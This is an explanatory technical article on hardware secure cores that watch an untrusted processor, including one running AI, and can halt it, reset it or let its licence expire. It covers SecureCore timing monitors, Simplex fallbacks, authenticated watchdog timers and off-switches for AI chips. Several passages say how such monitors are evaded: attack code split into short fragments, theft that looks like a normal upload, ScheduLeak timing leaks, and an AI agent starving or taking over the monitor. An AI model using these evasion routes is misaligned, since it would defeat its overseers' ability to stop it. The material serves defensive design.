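# Secure core processors that monitor and can halt AI systems

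## What a secure core is and what it takes to stop another processor

A secure core is a small, trusted processor that monitors another processor and can stop it or withhold permission to run. The monitored processor, called the main processor, is untrusted and runs the AI system or controller. It may be a single cheap microcontroller that reads a drone's sensors and drives its motors. In an AI data centre, it is a large group of AI accelerators, which are chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that do the arithmetic of AI models.

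More limited security processors already sit in phones, laptops and servers, where they mostly hold encryption keys and check software before it starts. Few have any authority over the main processor once it is running. Engineers have experimented with that authority in embedded controllers, and AI governance researchers now propose it for AI chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that would work only while they held a valid permit, so that governments and developers could enforce safety rules. Any such mechanism has to withstand attacks from the software it supervises, which may be an AI agent that can write and run its own code.

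### Why a monitor needs its own hardware

The simplest monitor is a program that runs on the computer it guards. Antivirus software works this way, and *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) identifies the basic flaw, which is that software cannot effectively verify itself. A processor gives each running program a privilege level, with applications at the bottom, the operating system above them, and firmware, the code built into the device, above that. Malware that reaches the antivirus program's level can switch it off. Moving the monitor up a level helps only until malware reaches that level too. By the late 1990s, malware writers had begun to target firmware and bootloaders (the code that loads the operating system), which antivirus programs rarely checked.

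A monitor on separate hardware avoids this contest as long as no instruction on the main processor can reach its memory or registers. *Securing Real-Time Internet-of-Things* (Chen, Hasan and Mohan, 2017) traces one version of the idea to Simplex, a scheme from control engineering. In Simplex, a minimal, verified controller takes over when a complex, high-performance one fails. In the security version, a small trusted core watches the complex processor's timing, its memory accesses and the requests its programs make to the operating system.

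A secure core's small size matters as much as its separation from the main processor. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a protection to hold, and every line of code in it could contain a mistake. The trust anchor, or root of trust, is the component that designers assume behaves correctly and that every other check depends on. It is often a short program in the chip's read-only memory, because no program runs before it that could check it. A secure core has its own trusted computing base and has to read data from the main processor, so separate hardware reduces the ways to attack it but does not eliminate them.

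### Observing, deciding and stopping

A secure core has three jobs, and a design can do one well and another badly.

A secure core needs a physical path to the main processor's activity in order to observe it. *Security Interface for Execution Control from a Tightly-Coupled Security Core* (February 2026) describes a design that runs wires from a small security core into the internals of an ordinary processor on the same chip. The core can read the program counter, the register that tracks which instruction comes next, without slowing the processor, but it must halt the processor to inspect program memory. Reading the general registers while the processor runs requires an extra bank of memory. A reduced variant copies only four critical registers, so an attacker who knew this could use the others undetected. The designers have tested the interface only in logic simulation.

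These raw signals still need interpreting. For a motor controller with a fixed routine, a late or unexpected instruction is good evidence of trouble. But a language model executes much the same instructions whether it is writing a recipe or malware, so low-level signals reveal little about what it is doing.

The secure core can decide when to stop another processor by using a fixed rule, triggered for example by a missed deadline or an attempt to access a forbidden memory address, or a statistical test for unusual behaviour. It may also leave the decision to a person or a remote server and only carry it out. The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026), on safety in robots and other AI systems with bodies, distinguishes protective devices that react when a limit is crossed from emergency stops that an operator sets off. An automatic trigger is faster, but each false alarm interrupts useful work.

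Stopping can take several forms:

- **Halting the clock or the pipeline** (the stages through which instructions pass) freezes the main processor with its memory intact. The secure core can inspect it and let it resume.
- **Asserting reset** discards the running state and restarts the processor from its first instruction. That clears malware living only in working memory, but the same faulty software loads again unless something checks it on the way in.
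- **Cutting power** leaves the main processor nothing to run on. It loses all unsaved work, and the secure core needs a supply of its own.
- **Blocking input and output** lets the processor go on computing while it can no longer send a message or move a motor.
- **Letting a permission expire** requires no stop signal. The main processor works under a licence, a signed, limited permission that lets a chip go on working for a set time or number of operations, and stops when the licence runs out.

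Stopping a processor does not always make a system safe. A drone falls if its flight controller halts in mid-air, which is why Simplex keeps a simple controller in reserve. An AI model halted on one set of accelerators may also have copies elsewhere, and the chip is only one of several places where operators could shut a system down.

### Degrees of isolation

Each step away from the main processor raises cost or reduces speed or visibility. The cheapest arrangement adds no processor. TrustZone, from the chip designer Arm, divides one physical core into a normal world for the operating system and its applications and a secure world for a small trusted program. A hardware signal marks each memory access as secure or non-secure, and the memory system blocks normal-world requests for secure memory. Nyman, McGillion and Asokan (2015), in *On Making Emerging Trusted Execution Environments Accessible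 to Developers*, note that using one core for both worlds lowers the cost per unit.

A supervisor in TrustZone may not get to run when it needs to. A core can be in only one world at a time, and Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2020) explains that the normal-world operating system typically schedules the secure world. Untrusted software can therefore keep the trusted program from running. Arm accepts this for services such as key storage, which leak no secrets when they are denied processor time. The arrangement can ensure "confidentiality but not availability", but a monitor is useless if it never runs. The remedy is a secure interrupt, a signal that forces the core to stop its current work and run trusted code, at a priority the normal world cannot override.

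Sharing a core also creates side channels, which are unintended leaks of information through timing, power use, shared caches or similar physical effects. The two worlds exchange data through shared memory, and *MATEE* (2026) describes attacks that use a forged identifier to gain access to such memory.

A separate core on the same chip can run at the same time as the main processor. Apple's phones and computers contain one called the Secure Enclave. According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, it is designed to protect user data even after an attacker has compromised the main operating system's kernel. Because it has its own core, malicious software cannot spy on it by sharing that core. It uses a region of the device's ordinary memory, so a hardware engine encrypts what it writes there and checks each block when it is read back. Such coprocessors take up silicon, are generally less powerful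 than the main core, and lose time moving data back and forth. The Secure Enclave protects secrets and is not meant to police applications. A core that supervises another processor also needs the privileged wiring of the 2026 design.

An external chip can operate without sharing any resources with the main processor. Google's Titan sits on the server's circuit board between the memory that stores the boot firmware and the first privileged component to read it. Google Cloud explains that this position lets Titan observe every byte of that firmware. However, a chip on the board can monitor only the signals that cross its wires, so it cannot read the processor's registers. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* describes how Google combines Titan with a root of trust called Caliptra inside each chip package.

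None of these arrangements by itself stops an owner who physically modifies the hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore proposes a sealed unit, in which an auditable processor monitors the AI accelerator's use and an enclosure protects both from tampering. This requires new hardware that does not yet exist at the required level of security. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls for resistance even to state-level adversaries, and for designs open enough that rival parties could inspect them.

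### A check at start-up and a hold on continued operation

An isolated chip cannot necessarily stop another processor. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most business PCs, is usually a separate chip, but it only responds to commands from the computer's software. Osborn and Challener attribute this partly to price, since the chip could add no more than a dollar to the cost of a PC. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the standard, said in 2008 that a TPM cannot control the software running on a PC.

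What a TPM does is help with a check at start-up, and such checks come in two forms. Under secure boot, each program verifies the signature of the next before handing over control, in a chain that begins at the trust anchor. If a signature is wrong, the device can refuse to continue. Measured boot keeps a record and leaves the judgement to others. Each program computes a hash of the next one, a short fingerprint that changes if the program changes, and sends it to the TPM, which updates a special register:

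new value = hash(old value followed by the new fingerprint)

Software cannot set the register directly. Because every update incorporates the previous value, the final value depends on which programs ran and in what order. Tying a disk-encryption key to that value keeps the disk locked if someone has altered the bootloader.

Both methods check software before it runs, so they don't catch a program that passes and is hijacked an hour later. AI adds another difficulty. *From bits to atoms* notes that the weights of models that control robots (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) typically load after boot and need a separate integrity check.

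A mechanism that controls whether a system can keep running must act repeatedly while the system runs. It can watch for violations, as a monitoring core does, or it can grant permission that expires. Off-switch proposals for AI accelerators use expiring permission. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes circuits inside the chip that check signed licences. Letting a licence expire requires no understanding of what the model is doing, but someone outside the system needs a good reason to renew it or refuse.

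### Proving a machine's state from a distance

That outsider can get some of the evidence needed from remote attestation, in which a device sends a signed report to prove what hardware and software it is running. The outsider includes a nonce, a number used once, in the request so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.

Suppose a company server has to check a laptop before admitting it to the network. The server sends the nonce 7391 (real ones are far longer and unpredictable). Software on the laptop passes the nonce to the TPM, which hashes it together with the boot registers, signs the result with a key reserved for this purpose and returns it. The server verifies the signature, confirms that the report contains 7391 and compares the registers with the expected values. Replaying a clean report from yesterday fails because it contains yesterday's nonce.

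The nonce proves that the device signed the report after the request, but not that the measurements are recent. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues warn in *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force overview of attestation, that a device may have collected the values long before signing them, and that its state may change immediately afterwards. A bad report also does not stop a machine by itself. Another party has to act on it by refusing a connection, a decryption key or the next licence.

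### Three attackers

How much isolation a secure core needs depends on who is trying to defeat it.

Every design must defend against software running on the main processor. *SoK* (Schneider, Masti and colleagues, 2022) ranks such attackers by what they control, from an ordinary program up to the operating system and the start-up firmware. An AI agent is an attacker of this kind, starting with the privileges its operator has granted and possibly finding a flaw that gives it more. Without touching the hardware, it can still send the secure core malformed requests or misleading data, or try to deprive it of processor time.

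A remote intruder comes in over a network, perhaps through the interface that administrators use to manage servers or through the update system. The most valuable target may be a signing key kept far from the chip, because a thief who had it could issue valid licences to forbidden users or withhold them from everyone else. An agent with network access and stolen credentials would also be a remote intruder.

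Someone who holds the hardware can also tap the wires between chips, open the package, or use fault injection, which means physically disturbing a chip, for example through its supply voltage, so that it makes an error in a security check. To counter fault injection, Apple uses monitoring circuits that stop the Secure Enclave's clocks if the voltage or frequency leaves the safe range. Schneider and colleagues surveyed protected environments that run on general-purpose processors and found none that defended against an attacker who opens or electrically disturbs the chip. Most commercial designs also excluded side-channel attacks from their stated protections. This gap may be tolerable for a drone owner worried about hackers, since the owner wants the secure core to work. But a chip meant to restrain its buyer has to withstand attacks by that buyer, and O'Gara and colleagues extend the list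 of attackers to well-resourced organisations and possibly states.

### What happens on silence

Every secure core will at some point break, crash or lose contact with whoever directs it, so the designer must decide in advance whether the main processor then stops or keeps running.

According to Arm, a phone usually cannot start if the code that initialises the chip fails verification. If only the trusted services fail, the designer may let the phone run without them. Apple's clock monitors stop the Secure Enclave itself, which suits a component that protects secrets. A supervisor that stopped itself in the same way would be dangerous if the main processor could run without it, since an attacker could trigger the stop to disable the supervisor.

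A watchdog timer resets a device unless it is renewed before it runs out, and some versions accept only a renewal authenticated by a remote server. More generally, a dead man's switch stops a system when an expected approval fails to arrive. It needs no "off" signal, so cutting the link no longer lets the main processor escape control. However, a network fault, or anyone able to cause one, can shut the machine down. This is less serious for an AI training run, which can usually resume from a saved copy, than for an aircraft, which needs its controller until it has landed. Longer permissions and reduced modes of operation make shutdowns less disruptive, but they give a compromised system more time.

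Designs that differ widely in size and purpose can be compared by asking the same things of each:

- Where does the secure core sit, and what does it share with the main processor?
- What can it see while the main processor is running?
- What can it stop, and by what physical means?
- What does it do when an expected message fails to arrive?
- Who holds the keys that authorise its software and its commands?

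## Watching a controller from a second core on the same chip

Controllers, the computers that run motors, valves and engines, are the easiest computers to supervise from a separate core because they repeat one short job many times a second. In each round, a controller reads its sensors, calculates a command and sends it. Engineers already measure how long each round takes, since a late command can do as much harm as a wrong one. A secure core can use the same measurements to detect added code.

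### Simplex and its first use against malware

Simplex, the scheme that keeps a simple controller in reserve, has three parts. A complex controller runs the machine in normal conditions. It performs well, but nobody can fully verify it. A safety controller performs less well but is simple enough to prove correct. A decision module compares the machine's physical state with a safety envelope, a set of limits worked out in advance, and switches to the safety controller when the machine is about to cross them.

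Engineers built Simplex to limit the harm from software bugs and have applied it to remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft electronics. Early versions ran all three parts as programs on one computer, where a fault in the operating system could disable them together. If malware infects the controller, a decision module that monitors only the machine being controlled cannot detect that the controller is secretly copying data. The module also guards only against the dangers its designers listed. The Stuxnet worm sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment by driving motors at 1,410 Hz and then 2 Hz, when their normal range was 807 to 1,210 Hz. A decision module with no rule about motor frequency would have passed those commands on.

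*S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) extended the decision module to watch the computer as well as the machine. The test machine was an inverted pendulum, a rod hinged to a cart that has to keep moving to hold the rod upright. An ordinary Intel PC ran the complex controller. The safety controller, the decision module and a timing monitor ran on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, and all sensor readings and motor commands passed through it. The PC sent the FPGA a short message when the control task started and ended, and further messages while the PC was idle. Without the idle messages, malware could leave the control task untouched and run when the PC was supposed to be idle.

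Each round of the control code took between 4.8 and 5.4 microseconds. To allow for connection delays, the FPGA accepted times from 4.6 to 5.7 microseconds and switched to the safety controller if a round fell outside that range. The researchers imitated malware by adding loops of arithmetic to the control code, and even the shortest loop pushed the time outside the accepted range. The monitor could detect an intrusion within 5.7 microseconds, while plain Simplex needed five rounds of the control loop, or 100 milliseconds, to detect an attacker driving the motor at full voltage to topple the rod.

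These figures come from a computer with unusually little background activity. The researchers disabled interrupts during the control task and switched off a neighbouring core that shared a cache with the controller's core. Even then, a few harmless rounds took much longer than the rest because messages to the FPGA waited behind other traffic on the shared connection.

### How SecureCore collects its evidence

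In S3A, the untrusted PC reported its own progress, so malware that learned the expected timing could send convincing messages. SecureCore, which Yoon, Mohan, Choi, Kim and Sha published in 2013, uses hardware to collect the evidence and moves the monitor onto the same multicore chip as the main processor, with each on its own core. Chen and colleagues note that regulations for certain systems, such as avionics, restrict the use of additional cores, which leaves those cores free for security work.

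*Secure and Dependable Cyber-Physical System Architectures* (Yoon, 2017) sets out two requirements for the design. The secure core must be able to observe the main processor without being observed by it, and it must be able to intercept whatever the main processor exchanges with the outside world.

Programmers insert a trace instruction at the start of the control program and at the end of each block of code. Whenever the main processor executes one, a circuit called the Timing Trace Module copies the clock count, the program counter and the running program's identifier directly from the processor to a small memory that only the secure core can read. The control program registers its identifier at the start, and the circuit ignores trace instructions from any other program, so an infected second program cannot forge entries. At the end of each round, the secure core reads the full sequence.

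### Learning normal timing

The secure core checks that sequence against a record of normal behaviour. Engineers collect this record before the system goes into service, while they still trust the software. They arrange the recorded traces into a tree of all the paths the program took, then estimate how likely each running time is for every block on every path.

An average would be too crude for this. The times for one block in Yoon's test program clustered around several values, including about 273,000 and 275,000 clock cycles, depending on the input and on what was in the cache. Yoon used kernel density estimation, which draws a small bell curve at each observed time and averages the curves:

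f(e) = (1/m) × [K(e − e₁) + K(e − e₂) + … + K(e − eₘ)]

Here e₁ to eₘ are the m observed times and K is the bell curve. f(e) is higher where more of the observed times lie close to e. During operation, the secure core looks up the estimated probability of the narrow band that each new time falls in. If that probability is below a chosen threshold, θ, the secure core treats the round as malicious. A higher threshold catches more attacks but produces more false alarms.

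Yoon applied the test to each block separately because small, normal variations add up over a whole round and could hide a short burst of foreign code. Checking by block also reveals when the program has skipped a block or never left one.

### Handing over control

The safety controller runs continuously on the secure core and receives the same sensor data as the complex controller. When a block fails the timing test, the decision module switches the machine to the safety controller's commands without a gap. The secure core then has the main processor reset and reloaded with a clean copy of the control program from protected memory.

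The main processor could take back control after the reload, but Yoon warns that an attacker might then trigger repeated switches and time them to damage the machine. The alternative is to leave the main processor off until an engineer has investigated.

The safety controller also takes over if the complex controller doesn't send a command in time. The decision module detects this with a watchdog timer, which it sets while it waits for each command.

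All this depends on a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating systems that divides the hardware between them. It gives each core its own region of memory and blocks attempts to cross the boundary. It also hides the machine's sensors and motors from the main processor, so all readings and commands pass through a program on the secure core. Otherwise a compromised controller could flood the connection and prevent the safety controller from using it. For similar reasons, the secure core checks for new commands on its own schedule, and the main processor cannot interrupt it.

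The arrangement has two drawbacks. Since all commands pass through the secure core, a crash there would cut the machine off from both controllers. The trusted computing base is also large. In Yoon's prototype the secure core ran Linux, so the protection depended on Linux and the hypervisor as well as the monitor. Yoon assumes that the hypervisor is sound, but cites work in which attackers inside one virtual machine took control of devices that belonged to another.

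### What the SecureCore tests found

Yoon built SecureCore in Simics, which simulates a complete computer, using a model of an eight-core Freescale processor with two cores switched on. The main core controlled a simulated inverted pendulum. Because the control code was too simple to vary much, Yoon added a signal-processing benchmark that followed one of three paths at random. Yoon then built the profile of normal timing from 10,000 clean rounds.

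The inserted attack copied some arrays and replaced the current motor command with the previous one. It started when the cart passed a set point, about 6.9 seconds into the run. The timing monitor detected it almost immediately, and the cart stayed on course. Plain Simplex reacted at about 9.5 seconds, after the cart had strayed, but the cart recovered. With no protection, the cart eventually went out of control.

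Yoon then varied the length of the malicious code and the threshold, and counted how many individual executions the monitor missed.

| Added code | Missed at θ = 0.01 | Missed at θ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 440 cycles | 81% | 55% |
| 720 cycles | 55% | 12% |
| 1,000 cycles | 12% | 0% |

These additions were tiny compared with blocks that took hundreds of thousands of cycles. An attack that has to run repeatedly gives the monitor many chances to detect it. If each miss were independent, code with a 55% chance of escaping detection on each run would have about a 1 in 400 chance of escaping ten times in a row. But Yoon concedes that an attacker could assemble an attack from fragments lasting under 100 cycles, which the method would detect poorly.

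Even a low rate of false alarms is an obstacle because the controller ran 100 rounds a second. The monitor wrongly flagged 1 of 1,024 clean rounds at the lower threshold and 7 of 1,015 at the higher one. At that speed, the higher threshold would produce a false alarm about every one and a half seconds and the lower one about every ten seconds, although a single event is too few to establish a rate. In the pendulum demonstration, Yoon kept the timing monitor off until the cart was halfway along its course, because a false alarm would have triggered the handover before the attack began.

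A false alarm in SecureCore only moves the machine to a less capable controller, but it is more disruptive under the cautious policy of keeping the main processor off until an engineer has inspected it. A practical system would need steadier timing or would have to wait for several suspicious rounds before reacting, which would give an attacker more time.

### Watching memory and system calls

Foreign code leaves traces other than timing, and Yoon's later work uses the same arrangement of cores to watch memory. A circuit called the Memometer monitors the addresses that the main processor requests and counts how often it requests each part of a chosen region. In one example, the circuit divided the code of the Linux kernel, the central part of the operating system, into 1,472 cells of 2 kilobytes and produced a new "heat map" of the counts every 10 milliseconds. The secure core compares these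 maps with normal ones, using methods borrowed from image recognition.

The kernel is a good region to monitor because every program needs its services. An unexpected program changes the map even if nobody has profiled it. Yoon tested the method on attacks that included rootkits, which hide inside the operating system. The method cannot detect activity that leaves the chosen region unchanged.

Yoon, Mohan and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Execution Contexts from System Call Distributions for Intrusion Detection*, had the hardware count system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, send data and so on. Normal rounds fall into a few clusters with similar counts. For a new round, the secure core calculates its distance from the nearest cluster:

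distance = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of counts for the new round and μ is the cluster's average. The matrix Σ records how much each count normally varies and which counts vary together, so one extra call of a kind whose count never varies weighs more than a large change in a count that always fluctuates.

The simulated test program resembled the software on a surveillance drone. It ran one round per second, taking a picture, compressing it, uploading it in about half of the rounds and writing a log entry. After training the monitor on 2,000 rounds without attacks, the researchers ran each of four attacks 300 times. The monitor caught every attempt to steal login details, blank out the picture or open a command shell. It also caught every attempt to send the picture to an attacker's server in rounds when the program made its own upload. When the program skipped its upload,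 the monitor caught only 1% of these attempts, because sending the stolen copy produced the same counts as a legitimate upload.

The monitor wrongly flagged 35 of 2,000 clean rounds, or 17 with a more tolerant setting, which means a false alarm every one or two minutes. It also can flag a round only after the round ends, which is too late to stop an attack that does immediate damage.

### Neural-network controllers

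SecureCore relies on the controller behaving predictably, but a neural network may not, and it can make a dangerous decision without any intruder. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) at the Sant'Anna School in Pisa treat the network as untrustworthy. Their design divides one chip into two domains. The rich domain runs Linux and the neural network. The safe domain runs the backup controller and the safety monitor, and handles the sensors and motors needed for safe operation. A hypervisor called CLARE keeps the domains apart and assigns each its own processor cores and memory.

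The researchers first used a pendulum on a rotating arm. The safe domain had one core and a small real-time operating system, while the network's domain had three cores. The network was small, with 769 adjustable parameters, and the researchers trained it in simulation.

The safety monitor ignores how the network reached its command and looks at the pendulum. Four numbers describe the pendulum's state, x: the angles of the arm and the rod, and the speed at which each is changing. The monitor combines them into an instability index:

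index = xᵀPx

The matrix P sets how much each number counts. Engineers calculate it in advance so that the backup controller can recover from any state with an index below 1. When the index reaches 1, the backup takes over. It returns control only once the index has fallen below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching between the two controllers. In one test, a hard push led the network to drive the pendulum towards instability. The monitor switched to the backup, which steadied the pendulum and then returned control to the network.

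Even with this check, one bad command could push the pendulum past the point of recovery before the monitor's next reading. Strictly speaking, the monitor should test the predicted next state. The team left out this prediction because computing time was limited, and it never saw the problem in its experiments.

The researchers did not rely on the network's speed as a sign of health because it varied too much. Over 10,000 trials, sending the state to the network and getting a command back took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, just inside the 4-millisecond deadline. If a timing profile allowed that range, a lot of foreign code could run undetected. Calculating the instability index, by contrast, never took more than 0.4 microseconds. The monitor does check that a fresh command has arrived, so the backup takes over if the network misses its deadline.

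The second test used a wheeled rover in a corridor about 20 metres long. The safe domain measured distances with lidar, a laser rangefinder, and capped the rover's speed at 1.5 and then 1 metre per second as obstacles came closer. At the closest range it stopped the rover until a person approved a restart. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safe domain ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They also simulated an attack, through the network's internet connection, that doubled the speed the network requested. The rover weaved, but it stayed within the speed limits and finished the course.

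The experiments give stronger evidence for the fallback mechanism than for the isolation. The simulated attacker changed a setting that the researchers had provided for the test, and did not try to break the hypervisor. On the rover, the safe domain ran a stripped-down Linux because the robot software needed it, so the trusted side included a lot of unverified code. Three of the researchers have financial ties to Accelerat, the company behind CLARE.

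### A security core wired into the pipeline

SecureCore's circuits pass a few chosen signals to the monitoring core, and its hypervisor keeps the cores apart. *Security Interface for Execution Control from a Tightly-Coupled Security Core* describes the Secure Heterogeneous Architecture, which gives its security core far more access and separates the cores through their wiring. Both of the architecture's cores use RISC-V, a processor instruction set that anyone may implement.

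The separation depends on which addresses each processor has. A processor reaches every memory cell and device by its numerical address. The security core has addresses for everything in the system, including registers inside the main processor, so it can read the main processor's program counter with an ordinary load instruction, as if it were reading from a peripheral. The main processor has addresses only for its own share of the system, so no instruction it executes can refer to the security core's memory.

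The designers chose an access method for each part of the main processor because some parts are too busy for a second reader and others are unsafe to change while a program is using them.

| Part of the main processor | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Program counter | Live, with little extra circuitry | Possible live, but a halt is advisable |
| Instruction memory | Needs a halt | Needs a halt |
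| General registers | Live only with an extra copy of the registers | Needs a halt |
| Control and status registers | Live | Live |
| Data memory and peripherals | Live, with a delay if both cores want the same device | Live, with the same delay |

The main processor has to halt while the security core accesses instruction memory, because the main processor fetches two instructions at a time and so occupies both of the memory's access ports. A third port would take up much more chip area. The designers accept the interruption because they expect the security core to inspect program code mainly at start-up or after another check has found a fault. For data memory and peripherals, the security core always has priority. If the main processor is already waiting for a slow device, the security core's request goes first and the main processor's request restarts afterwards.

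Because the security core can write to the main processor's program counter, it can send the processor to an address of its choice, such as the start of a recovery routine. It can also halt the processor, replace damaged code and let the processor resume. SecureCore, by contrast, has to reset the main processor and reload the whole program.

The two cores also need to exchange messages, and an attacker could exploit any channel they share. The design uses two one-way buffers. To send a message, the main processor waits until its outgoing buffer is unlocked, writes the data and raises an interrupt. The security core may ignore the interrupt. If it responds, it locks the buffer so the contents cannot change, then checks them.

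In the other direction, the main processor has less control. It cannot lock the buffer to block a message or mask the interrupt, so altered software cannot set the processor to ignore the signal. The interrupt still does not guarantee the intended response, because the code that handles it runs on the main processor. Halting the processor is a stronger measure because it does not depend on that code.

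The designers have tested the interface only in simulation. They expect little loss of performance but report no measurements of speed, chip area or power, and they have not yet confirmed that the small core can keep up with its tasks. The interface supplies data and controls but no detection method, so software on the security core would have to recognise an attack. The design also has no backup controller like the one in Simplex.

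### When the workload is irregular

A detection method for that interface would be harder to apply to AI software than to a pendulum. Nesti and colleagues explain that AI frameworks and accelerators are designed for fast average response times, not dependable worst-case ones. GPUs shorten the typical response but make delays highly variable, and networks that share an accelerator interfere with each other, which adds to the variation. Engineers can reduce this variation by using a real-time operating system or reserving part of the cache for critical code, but they lose some performance. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their system-call method may fail on programs without a regular pattern, such as those that interact with users frequently.

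Engineers also have to repeat the profiling whenever the software changes. Mohan and colleagues considered this acceptable because safety-critical controllers rarely change and trusted staff install updates on site. Developers of AI models release new versions far more often.

Even if timing were perfectly regular, the monitor would miss most of the risk from AI, because a model can cause harm while running exactly the code its developers installed. In the drone example, the monitor almost never noticed the theft of a picture when the program had skipped its own upload, because the theft then looked just like a legitimate upload. An AI agent that leaks a file may likewise use the same tools as one that sends a file on request.

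The Sant'Anna design avoids this by judging results, which requires a measurable definition of safety. For a pendulum, safety can be defined by its angles and speeds, but nobody has a comparable formula for the emails or code that a language model writes. Guillotine, a design that uses separate cores to supervise a large AI model, has the same problem.

Attackers can exploit regularity too. Chen and colleagues describe ScheduLeak, an attack that requires only a low-priority program on the controller. The attacker uses it to observe when the processor is busy and can work out when a chosen task runs, with up to 99% success if tasks take fixed times. The attacker can then time further spying to coincide with that task. The same group has proposed software defences against related leaks.

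### The secure core as a target

An attacker who cannot deceive the secure core may try to take it over, and what they would gain depends on the design. In SecureCore, the attacker would control the motors and could reset the main processor. In the 2026 design, the attacker could read and rewrite everything on the main processor and redirect it. The main processor would have no defence, because it does not check messages from the security core and cannot block them.

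The designers argue that one-way access protects the security core. It rules out direct tampering, but the security core still has to read messages and memory that an attacker may have prepared. A bug in the code that interprets them could let the attacker in, as flaws in the management processors of existing computers have shown. The security core's owner can fix such bugs by replacing its software, but this makes control over updates as important as the wiring that enforces one-way access. The preprint does not specify who may authorise updates.

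Designers can make the secure core less useful to an intruder by giving it fewer powers. If the core could only read traces and trigger a reset, an intruder who controlled it could interrupt the main processor but not secretly alter its work. However, the core would also be unable to repair the main processor without restarting it.

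## A timer that resets the device unless a server renews it

CIDER, a recovery system for small internet-connected devices, makes repairs only right after a reset. Xu, Huber and colleagues designed it to work even when an attacker controls all of a device's ordinary software (*Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things*, 2019).

The conference talk *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the IoT* gives the example of a company that manages smart traffic lights across California. The lights all run the same software, so an attacker who finds one flaw can take over all of them. Malware in full control of a light can ignore the company's updates, so workers would have to visit each junction to remove it. Data centres avoid such visits by giving each server a separate management processor with its own operating system and network connection, but this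 is too expensive for small devices.

Xu and colleagues say that a server "dominates" a device if it can choose any code and force the device to run it within a fixed time. For a traffic light, the time limit might be an hour, and the code might be corrected software or a stopgap routine that flashes the lights red. Remote attestation lets a server check which software a device has started, whereas dominance lets the server choose that software. CIDER does not detect attacks, so an administrator has to learn of the problem some other way and prepare the corrected software.

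### Gated boot and the reset trigger

Dominance consists of gated boot and a reset trigger. Gated boot ensures that the device starts only software the server currently approves. The reset trigger forces the device back into gated boot, whatever its software is doing.

Gated boot runs immediately after each reset. In its simplest form, it computes a fingerprint of the device's software, gets a nonce from the server and sends both back with the device's signature. The server replies with either a signed approval or the name of an update. If the server names an update, gated boot downloads it and installs it over the old software. Secure boot, by contrast, would only refuse to start unapproved software.

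The signature relies on the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), an industry standard for attestation on low-cost chips. Each device holds a unique 256-bit secret. In CIDER, early start-up code derives two pairs of keys from this secret. The first pair stays the same for the life of the device, while the second also depends on the software's fingerprint, so altered software gets different keys. The start-up code then blocks access to the secret, erases the first pair's private key and gives the second pair to the ordinary software, which uses it to identify itself to the server.

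These keys show which software the device started, so malware that later hijacks an approved program can use that program's keys. The fingerprint also covers only the first part of the software to load, though some operating systems can extend the check to much of the rest.

### Isolation in time

Unlike SecureCore's monitor, CIDER's start-up code never runs at the same time as untrusted software. After a reset, it runs alone from a clean state, finishes its work, locks its code and secrets, and hands over control until the next reset. Xu and colleagues call this isolation in time.

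The locks are latches, hardware switches with two states, open and locked. Software can lock a latch, but only a reset can open it, so even software with full control of the processor cannot undo the lock. A write latch makes part of the device's storage read-only, which protects gated boot's code. A read-write latch blocks all access to a region, which protects the device's secret.

Gated boot also clears its secrets from working memory before untrusted software starts, so they cannot leak through a side channel. The reset timer has to run alongside untrusted software, but it needs only the server's public key, which is not secret.

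### The authenticated watchdog timer

Software renews an ordinary watchdog timer by writing a fixed value to a register. Malware can write the same value and keep the device running indefinitely.

A timer that nobody could postpone would solve this, and Xu and colleagues begin with such a design. However, it would also reset healthy devices, perhaps during a critical operation. Their authenticated watchdog timer (AWDT) allows a delay only if the server has signed for it. It has three functions:

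- **AWDT_Init(T, K)** starts the timer, which will reset the device after T seconds. K is the server's public key, which the timer uses to check signatures. Gated boot calls this function before handing over control, and no software can cancel it or call it again until the next reset.
- **AWDT_GetNonce** returns an unpredictable nonce.
- **AWDT_PutTicket** gives the timer a DeferralTicket, which contains the nonce, a number of seconds and the server's signature on both. If the nonce and signature are valid, the timer adds those seconds to the time remaining.

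The untrusted software carries messages between the timer and the server. It gets a nonce from the timer, sends the server a request signed with its DICE key, and passes the server's ticket back to the timer. If it does not do this, the device resets sooner. It cannot forge a ticket without the server's private key, and the nonce prevents it from reusing one. The server can therefore force a reset by not sending a ticket, which makes this a dead man's switch. The licences proposed for AI chips use the same principle, as do the heartbeats in Guillotine, a design for supervising an AI model.

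The software can check how much time remains and, before the reset, save its work and put any machinery into a safe state. To replace the software, the server can issue a short-lived ticket that lets the device run until a convenient time for the reset.

Xu and colleagues assume that the server is secure. Anyone who stole its private key could sign updates for every device that trusts it, and the reset timer would help the thief install them.

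### Starting without contacting the server

Contacting the server at every start would delay the device by several seconds. It would also expose gated boot's networking code, which is large and processes messages from the internet.

CIDER avoids most of this by having the ordinary software obtain a BootTicket in advance. A BootTicket is the server's signed permission for the next start, and it includes a nonce that gated boot created during the current start. After a reset, gated boot checks the signature, the nonce, and that the software's fingerprint is the same as at the previous start. If all three checks pass, it starts the software without using the network. Gated boot creates a new nonce at each start, so a BootTicket works only once.

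If there is no valid BootTicket, gated boot starts a separate recovery module that contains the networking code. CIDER treats this module as untrusted, so it locks the latches and starts the timer, with a limit of seconds or minutes, before the module runs. The module downloads a BootTicket or an update, saves it and resets the device. Gated boot then checks the saved download.

An attacker who exploited a flaw in the recovery module would control the device only until the timer expired, but could attack again after each reset. Xu and colleagues suggest that the internet provider could block the attacker's traffic long enough for the device to download a fix.

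### How long unwanted software can last

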